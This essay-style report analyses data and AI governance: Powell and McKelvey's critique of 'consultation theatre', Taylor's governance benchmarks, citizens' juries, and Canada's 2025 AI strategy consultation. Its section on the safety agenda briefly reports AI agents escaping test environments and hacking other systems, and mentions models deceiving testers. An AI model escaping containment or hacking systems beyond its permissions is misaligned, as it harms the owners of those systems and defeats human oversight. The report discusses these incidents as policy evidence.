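Powell prefers to look for experience and complexity at any scale. She warns against "celebrating the 'small scale' for its own sake", and she does not value the Walworth clubs for their potential to grow. Large datasets can also contain plenty of experience and complexity. When the urban modeller Michael Batty and colleagues simulated how Londoners might travel after the pandemic lockdowns, depending on choices such as working from home, they got more varied results than they expected. Powell also gives the example of climate change, where someone in a flood experiences local weather but needs worldwide records to understand it as part of a shared change.

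Powell applies what she calls structural care to national systems. The idea comes from the political theorist Deva Woodly's description of Black Lives Matter as a movement for care through social structures as well as between individuals. Powell argues that care in data governance includes making regulations and, perhaps more importantly, "ensuring that these are enforced".

NHS England gave the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of health data, incorrect information about access to the platform. In June 2026 the minister Preet Kaur Gill apologised to MPs for the error. According to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026), Gill called it a documentation error that had not weakened the platform's safeguards. Even so, the Guardian needs accurate documents to do the job, and somebody has to keep checking them. In October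 the Guardian wrote to the minister about public and professional trust in the platform (National Data Guardian, *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP*, 2026).

Enforcing the usual procurement rules would not have stopped Palantir's pandemic contract, because those rules did not apply to it. NHS England and Palantir say the 2023 contract went through a competitive process, though critics dispute that it was fair. If it was fair, Palantir would still have won even if the authorities had enforced every rule. People who object to the company itself need a say in what the NHS buys, so structural care cannot replace the community control that Powell also wants.

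### Four benchmarks

*Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* (Taylor, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) offers a more definite way to assess such arrangements. It revises the framework that Linnet Taylor proposed in 2017 and sets four benchmarks: public goods, inclusion, accountability and global responsibility. It applies them to models such as data trusts, in which trustees look after data for others, and data cooperatives, which belong to their members. The comparison with Powell's cases below is this report's own.

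Under the first benchmark, good governance preserves and strengthens public infrastructure and public goods. Knowle West's result is mixed, because the shared readings were meant as a common resource and showed what the council had lost, but did not restore the lost service. The Walworth clubs would do well if they used their data to improve local services, and badly if they sold it for the benefit of 300 people. Powell's criticism of Palantir is strongest on this benchmark, because she sees health data as something the public built up together through the NHS.

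Inclusion ought to be a great strength of the clubs, since they would begin with people whom technology policy usually ignores, but the conditions for joining work against it. Walworth residents told the researchers that they cared about including people who don't use the internet, yet members would have to keep in touch by WhatsApp. Someone who works evenings may not manage a meeting every two weeks, and the poorest may not have a pound to save. A club could fix much of this by phoning members, holding meetings at flexible times and waiving the savings requirement.

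Accountability, which for Taylor and colleagues includes people's ability to contest decisions, is the weakest point. No one has to respond to a data walk. The Walworth plan sets out no procedure for complaints against a club or the committee, and outside bodies would not have to respond to either. The NHS platform, despite its faults, has more formal accountability than anything Powell proposes for Walworth, since it has legal data controllers and a watchdog, and MPs can question ministers about it.

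Powell notes that data processing can shift environmental harm onto fragile places far from where the data was collected, but her neighbourhood projects have no way of dealing with this. Sheffield's councillors did rather better on global responsibility, since their motion objected to companies deeply involved with military and intelligence services. A local body can evidently consider distant harms when deciding what to say about a supplier.

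Arne Hintz welcomes the benchmarks in a published commentary, *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance* (2025), but wants more attention to how affected people would take part in decisions. He draws on research into citizens' juries and similar exercises in Britain by Dencik's former colleagues at Cardiff University, with whom he works. They found that people without expertise could discuss data and AI in enough depth to make policy recommendations, some of which influenced policy. But the exercises usually did not give citizens the power to decide. Organisers also had a lot of freedom to frame the discussion, and could steer people towards accepting a use of data.

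Hintz's warning about organisers applies to Walworth too. The researchers asked residents which data they wanted, but the plan already included fortnightly meetings, savings and health data. Residents might have preferred an archive of local history and no health data. Hintz proposes using several routes together, including new institutions for managing data, campaigns and community activism, with civic control over both particular AI systems and the norms behind them.

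The new NHS tender would be a good place to try this. Before it opens in 2027, ministers could guarantee that local health boards may refuse individual tools, and require each board to publish the reasons for its decision when residents object to a tool. A neighbourhood committee would still have no veto, but its local board could no longer refer it to NHS England.

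## Who gets a say in AI regulation

Sheffield's councillors objected to a specific contract, but national AI policy starts earlier, when a government is still deciding which problems to regulate and whom to consult. Powell has taken part in AI policymaking in Britain, and Fenwick McKelvey, a communications scholar at Concordia University, has done so in Canada. When they compared their experiences, both suspected that some of the consultations they had joined were for show.

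Powell and McKelvey, in *AI policymaking as drama* (2024), compare policymaking to a play, with stages, changes of scene and parts for academics. They use the term "consultation theatre" for consultation that displays a government's openness without affecting its decision. They argue that organisers control who speaks and about what, that each change of topic sidelines some of the participants, and that the roles offered to academics limit what they can say. As a result, some subjects and people drop out of AI policy without anyone having to argue against them.

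### Stages, scenes and roles

In 2023 the Canadian innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, presented the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act to a parliamentary committee. He said that "more than 300 meetings or consultations" had informed the process. Andrew Clement, a critical scholar of technology, eventually obtained a list of them. Most were with industry, and most took place after the government released the bill. One of the two authors was on the list because of what had seemed a friendly meeting, also held after the release.

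This is their best evidence because it rests on a document as well as their impressions. It shows that the minister used the number misleadingly, but not that the meetings had no effect. Companies may have used the meetings to lobby and got changes they wanted, even if consulting academics was only for show.

The British example is the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, an invitation-only meeting that the prime minister convened for many industry representatives, a few senior politicians and some academics. Powell and McKelvey say that very few of Britain's civil society groups were invited. A research consultancy ran a parallel programme, the AI Fringe, with sessions on work, access rights and public accountability. Powell and McKelvey also say that the summit's declaration may have had a negligible effect on British regulation, while the Fringe's results included a draft bill on AI and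 employment rights from the Trades Union Congress. The groups excluded from the summit may therefore have lost more publicity than influence.

They also include the summit in their history of how the British agenda changed. In the mid-2010s, policymakers wanted statements of ethical principle, and companies set up ethics boards. By 2020 AI was causing harm despite these efforts, and the discussion turned to technical matters such as model design and auditing. By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the subject was existential risk, or threats to human survival. Within months the preferred word was "safety", which covered both doomsday scenarios and the testing of large general-purpose models. People who had become experts on one subject could find that officials had moved on to another.

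Some of this turnover was reasonable. ChatGPT changed what the public could do with AI, and a government still discussing ethics boards in 2023 would have looked negligent. The complaint is stronger when the old problem remains unsolved, and discriminatory algorithms were still a problem after officials became interested in large language models.

Academics who are invited can expect one of three roles. One is the consultant, who does sponsored research and may come to depend on the sponsor. Luke Stark of Western University turned down $60,000 from Google in 2021, after the company had fired many of its AI ethics staff, and Powell and McKelvey present this as a rare refusal.

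The "good academic" offers independent evidence. McKelvey tried this at a Canadian telecoms hearing in 2016, using a new method to show that a mobile company was giving some applications priority over others. The chair asked why the evidence had come so late, the company rejected the finding, and the hearing returned to questions of law. McKelvey takes this as a warning against expecting good data to convince a regulator. It may only show that evidence needs to be submitted earlier, since a regulator has good reason to distrust evidence that the other side has had no time to check.

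"Policy operators" build a public reputation and use it to steer the agenda. The paper's example is Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. In spring 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments, and then a second letter urging Parliament to pass the Canadian bill quickly. Champagne told the committee to read the first letter. He did not mention a civil society letter, signed by one of the paper's authors, that asked for changes to the bill. The bill died without becoming law, however, so even a famous operator has limited power.

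Powell and McKelvey add a fourth role, the "institutional killjoy", which they take from the anthropologist Tess Lea. A killjoy stays in the process, insists that officials keep their promises, honour contracts and account for what they spend, and points out which of today's omissions will cause trouble later. Clement's pursuit of the meeting list is a good example, although Powell and McKelvey do not call him a killjoy. The role's obvious weakness is that organisers can stop inviting someone who keeps challenging them. It works best where the killjoy has rights that do not depend on an invitation, such as access to official records.

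The argument rests mostly on the authors' own experience. They joke that "a proper academic" would have collected the submissions to a consultation and coded them systematically, which they say they did not do. Their account therefore helps explain how exclusion happens but offers little evidence of how often. They were also unhappy with the results of several of these processes, and people who lose an argument can feel that nobody listened. The same problem affected Powell's study of the Facebook group opposed to low-traffic neighbourhoods.

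### JUST AI as an alternative

Besides mapping publications, Powell's JUST AI network set out to change who took part in discussions of AI ethics and how they worked together. It borrowed methods from feminist research labs, moved slowly on purpose and made room for dissent. In 2020, Powell writes, it commissioned science fiction writers to base short stories on the work of new AI researchers, and presented the process at public salons. It also made a "reflection prototype", a tool that helps practitioners describe their own approach to ethics.

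The network supported racial justice fellowships at the Ada Lovelace Institute and helped create anti-racist procedures for recruiting and assessing the fellows. The fellowships went to artists and creative researchers, whose interests included AI at borders and gaps in policy on how AI affects racialised groups. A working group on "Deep Sustainability" brought together artists, people from the technology industry and experts in environmental activism to study the minerals, labour and energy behind computing.

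Another group, on Rights, Access and Refusal, drew on critical disability studies. Refusal here means a justified decision by a person or community not to be subject to an AI or data system. The group considered refusal alongside the right to use AI, and disabled people may well want both. Someone might rely on speech recognition to write and still object to software that assesses their benefits claim. European data protection law already gives individuals a limited right not to be subject to some fully automated decisions. A community's right to refuse would go further and raise the question of who may refuse on behalf of neighbours who want the system.

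According to Powell and McKelvey, environmental sustainability had become a recognised policy concern about a year after the project closed. Racial justice entered policy only as the correction of bias in particular systems, without the connection the fellows had made to exploitation and systemic injustice. Disability-led design and justified refusal remained marginal.

The authors do not claim that JUST AI put sustainability on the agenda, and it would be hard to show, because data centres were using more and more electricity and officials would probably have noticed without the artists' help. The pattern in which topics officials took up is more informative. They chose a problem they could measure in megawatts and a fault that engineers could try to fix, but left aside the topic that would have let people say no.

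JUST AI, too, had organisers who chose its themes and fellows, so they held the power that Powell and McKelvey criticise. They used it for people whom other organisers overlooked, but the project had little connection to official decision-making. The authors say its work sometimes felt out of step with the Ada Lovelace Institute's more direct policy work. A slow, open discussion can find neglected problems, but someone then has to take them to a minister while the minister is still interested.

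Powell wrote *How data governance happens (and why it matters)* (2025) with Chris Wiggins, an applied mathematician at Columbia University and chief data scientist at The New York Times. They argue that "data governance" is a vague term, and that this vagueness has consequences for ethics and AI. They want governance built around social participation, shared decision-making and a fair distribution of benefits and risks. These aims can conflict. A majority could vote to put a noisy data centre next to a poor minority, so a fair process would still need some limit on what it may decide.

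### Can the public judge technical risks?

Many people would say that AI is too technical for shared decision-making. Judging whether a model is safe to release takes expertise that few residents have, unlike judging whether a street has enough benches.

The best evidence against this comes from Cardiff's Data Justice Lab, which found that people without expertise can make policy recommendations about data and AI. Arne Hintz cites this finding in his commentary on Taylor's benchmarks. *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* (Hintz, Dencik and colleagues, 2022) reviewed British exercises in which members of the public learned about a subject, questioned experts and made recommendations. In 2019, a citizens' jury in Manchester considered AI decisions in criminal justice, recruitment and healthcare. In 2020, 100 people discussed health and care data at a summit in London, and a Citizens'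 Biometrics Council considered facial recognition.

They also interviewed 13 people who had organised such events. Most thought the method suited questions about data and AI, although some doubted that it could produce deep discussion of complex topics. One suggested breaking a technical issue into smaller pieces. Another pointed out that a debate about health data is also a debate about health, which participants know from their own lives. These organisers had reason to think well of their events, so their confidence is weaker evidence than the recommendations the participants produced.

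Hintz's warning about organisers applies to several of these events. Their organisers began by stressing the importance of data or AI and then asked how far to use it. This left participants little room to reject it altogether, even though the events were designed for participation. Some organisers said they wanted to build public trust. Hintz and colleagues also found that these exercises often had the most direct effect on policy when their questions were narrow, but narrow questions give the commissioning body more control over the agenda. An interviewee at University College Dublin described a government that picked the recommendations it liked and almost entirely ignored some reports.

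The objection about expertise still has some force. The British exercises were about uses of AI that people can picture, such as a police camera or a job application. None of them asked the public to work out whether an advanced model could deceive its testers, and a jury would be a poor way to find out. But a jury could hear experts' estimates of the risk and decide whether the benefits justified it. Experts have no special authority on that question, and their estimates often differ.

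### Powell's view of the safety agenda

Powell and McKelvey are sceptical about existential risk. They associate the idea with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, note that the technology industry funded much of the work on it, and describe the AI development behind this concern as speculative. They say journalists have encouraged the public to worry about existential risk and have taken claims about progress towards general AI at face value. They also mock AI executives who acted out "Oppenheimer-like regret".

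Funding is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it can't show that the claim is false. Tobacco companies would have been glad to fund research on air pollution, but their funding would not have made air pollution any less harmful. Powell and McKelvey's main point is that attention to distant catastrophes takes time away from present injustice. That point doesn't depend on the catastrophes being imaginary, but it is much easier to accept if they are.

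The word "speculative" is harder to justify now than when it was written. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. In December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

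These incidents are far less serious than human extinction and do not prove that it will happen. But they show that losing control of an AI system is a practical problem as well as a thought experiment, and the summit's call to test powerful models looks more sensible now than it did to its critics in 2024. The paper's doubt that AI can be made "safe" if policymakers get the process right has held up better, and a test environment that fails to contain an agent is a good reason to share it.

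The incidents also strengthen the case for giving more people a say, because the owners of the hacked systems presumably never agreed to bear the risk of someone else's experiment. A rule requiring companies to tell outsiders about dangerous tests would serve both safety and participation, even though the two compete for time on a conference programme.

### Canada's consultation of October 2025

Canada has since provided a good test of the argument. In October 2025 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, opened a 30-day public consultation on a new national AI strategy and appointed a task force of 28 experts. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a summary of the results by the innovation ministry (ISED), reports more than 11,300 participants and 64,600 answers to 26 questions. The ministry calls the consultation the largest public consultation in its history.

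The Canadian government asked how to speed up the safe adoption of AI, help Canadian companies grow and build infrastructure under Canadian control. It grouped trust, skills and safety under the one remaining heading. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that one could be forgiven for expecting a strategy about everything except regulation. She adds that short deadlines favour people with time and resources, and that the task force got extra time to finish its reports while the public got no extension.

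Membership of the task force was also controversial. It had no Black member until a group of Black academics complained and the government added a law student. ISED says the members came from universities, industry, think tanks and non-governmental organisations, while critics said civil society groups and human rights experts were missing. In *Canada Needs Independent Researchers to Get AI Policy Right*, Renee Black (2025) objected that many members from outside industry received substantial funding from large AI companies and Silicon Valley foundations. Her objection resembles Powell and McKelvey's worry about consultants, though funding alone does not show what advice a member gave.

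More than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for a longer deadline, a fairer task force and a new survey. The group behind the letter boycotted the process, and several signatories set up their own People's Consultation on AI. A boycott denies the government some legitimacy, but it removes the critics' views from the official data. That matters because the participants were not a random sample of Canadians. Of the 1,860 who named their sector, 35% worked in technology. Only 7.6% of those who gave a location were in Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live.

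ISED used four large language models to sort the answers and the experts' reports, and human reviewers checked the results. In *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, political scientist Blair Attard-Frost points out that respondents could not opt out of this. The models also sorted answers from people who objected to generative AI. Attard-Frost also says that the summary turned conflicting demands into "a false consensus" and did not show how common each view was.

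Journalists tried to fill that gap. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports a keyword count in which 35.6% of entries mentioned economic benefits, 34.6% mentioned harms, 27% mentioned environmental harms and 21% mentioned productivity. Counting words is crude, since a person can write "ethical" without being worried about anything, but the figures make it hard to claim that the public mainly wanted growth.

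So far the case fits the argument well, but the government's treatment of the experts' advice complicates it. For *An Illusion of Consensus*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist put all 32 task force reports into ChatGPT and Perplexity and compared the results with the official summary. He found that the government had consistently softened the experts' advice. The experts said that Canada was good at research but bad at turning it into products, that slow government was part of the problem, and that grants could shield companies from competition. Some wanted regulation quickly, while others feared it would hold back Canadian firms. The summary left out most of the bluntness and much of the disagreement.

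Geist was comparing one AI-assisted summary with another, and any summary loses some detail. But reporters who read the submissions themselves also found disagreement, and BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* calls the submissions a "fractured but urgent road map". Scassa notes that people put a spin on things without AI too. She also credits the government with publishing the raw data and the full reports, which made Geist's criticism possible.

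In summarising the advice on Canadian AI policy, officials blurred what both the experts and the public said. Scassa found calls for strict regulation, penalties and liability laws throughout the summary of public comments, but the conclusion reported a general consensus on certification, audits and AI literacy. The experts had better access than the public but no control over how officials reported their views. This supports Powell and McKelvey's first claim, about the power of organisers, more than it supports a complaint about rule by experts, since one would expect experts who ruled policy to have their advice reported intact.

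It is harder to say whether the consultation was just for show. The government published its strategy in June 2026, months later than it had first planned. The strategy centred on jobs, sovereignty and adoption, according to Ha (2026) in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*. These priorities were close to the government's original questions, as one would expect if it had made its decision before consulting. But many respondents and experts wanted the same things, and Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy*, reports that the strategy also promised to protect workers and children. Comparing the strategy with a draft written before the consultation would settle much of the question.

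In 2023 safety seemed to displace other subjects, but by 2025 the strategy had put it under the same heading as skills. People worried about advanced AI can evidently lose their place on the agenda, just as racial justice researchers did. They regained some of it on 2 October 2026, when the government launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence whose remit includes making AI safer. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 13 members, including Bengio, and describes them as leading thinkers, builders, researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, public servants and international experts. It does not mention seats for members of the public.

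The council will advise ministers, who will still make the decisions. To make expert and public advice harder to obscure, the government could let experts correct the summaries of their own reports, and it could publish a reply to the public's main proposals explaining which ones it rejected and why. A citizens' jury could also examine one contested question, such as when a community may refuse an AI system, if ministers agreed beforehand to respond to its recommendations.
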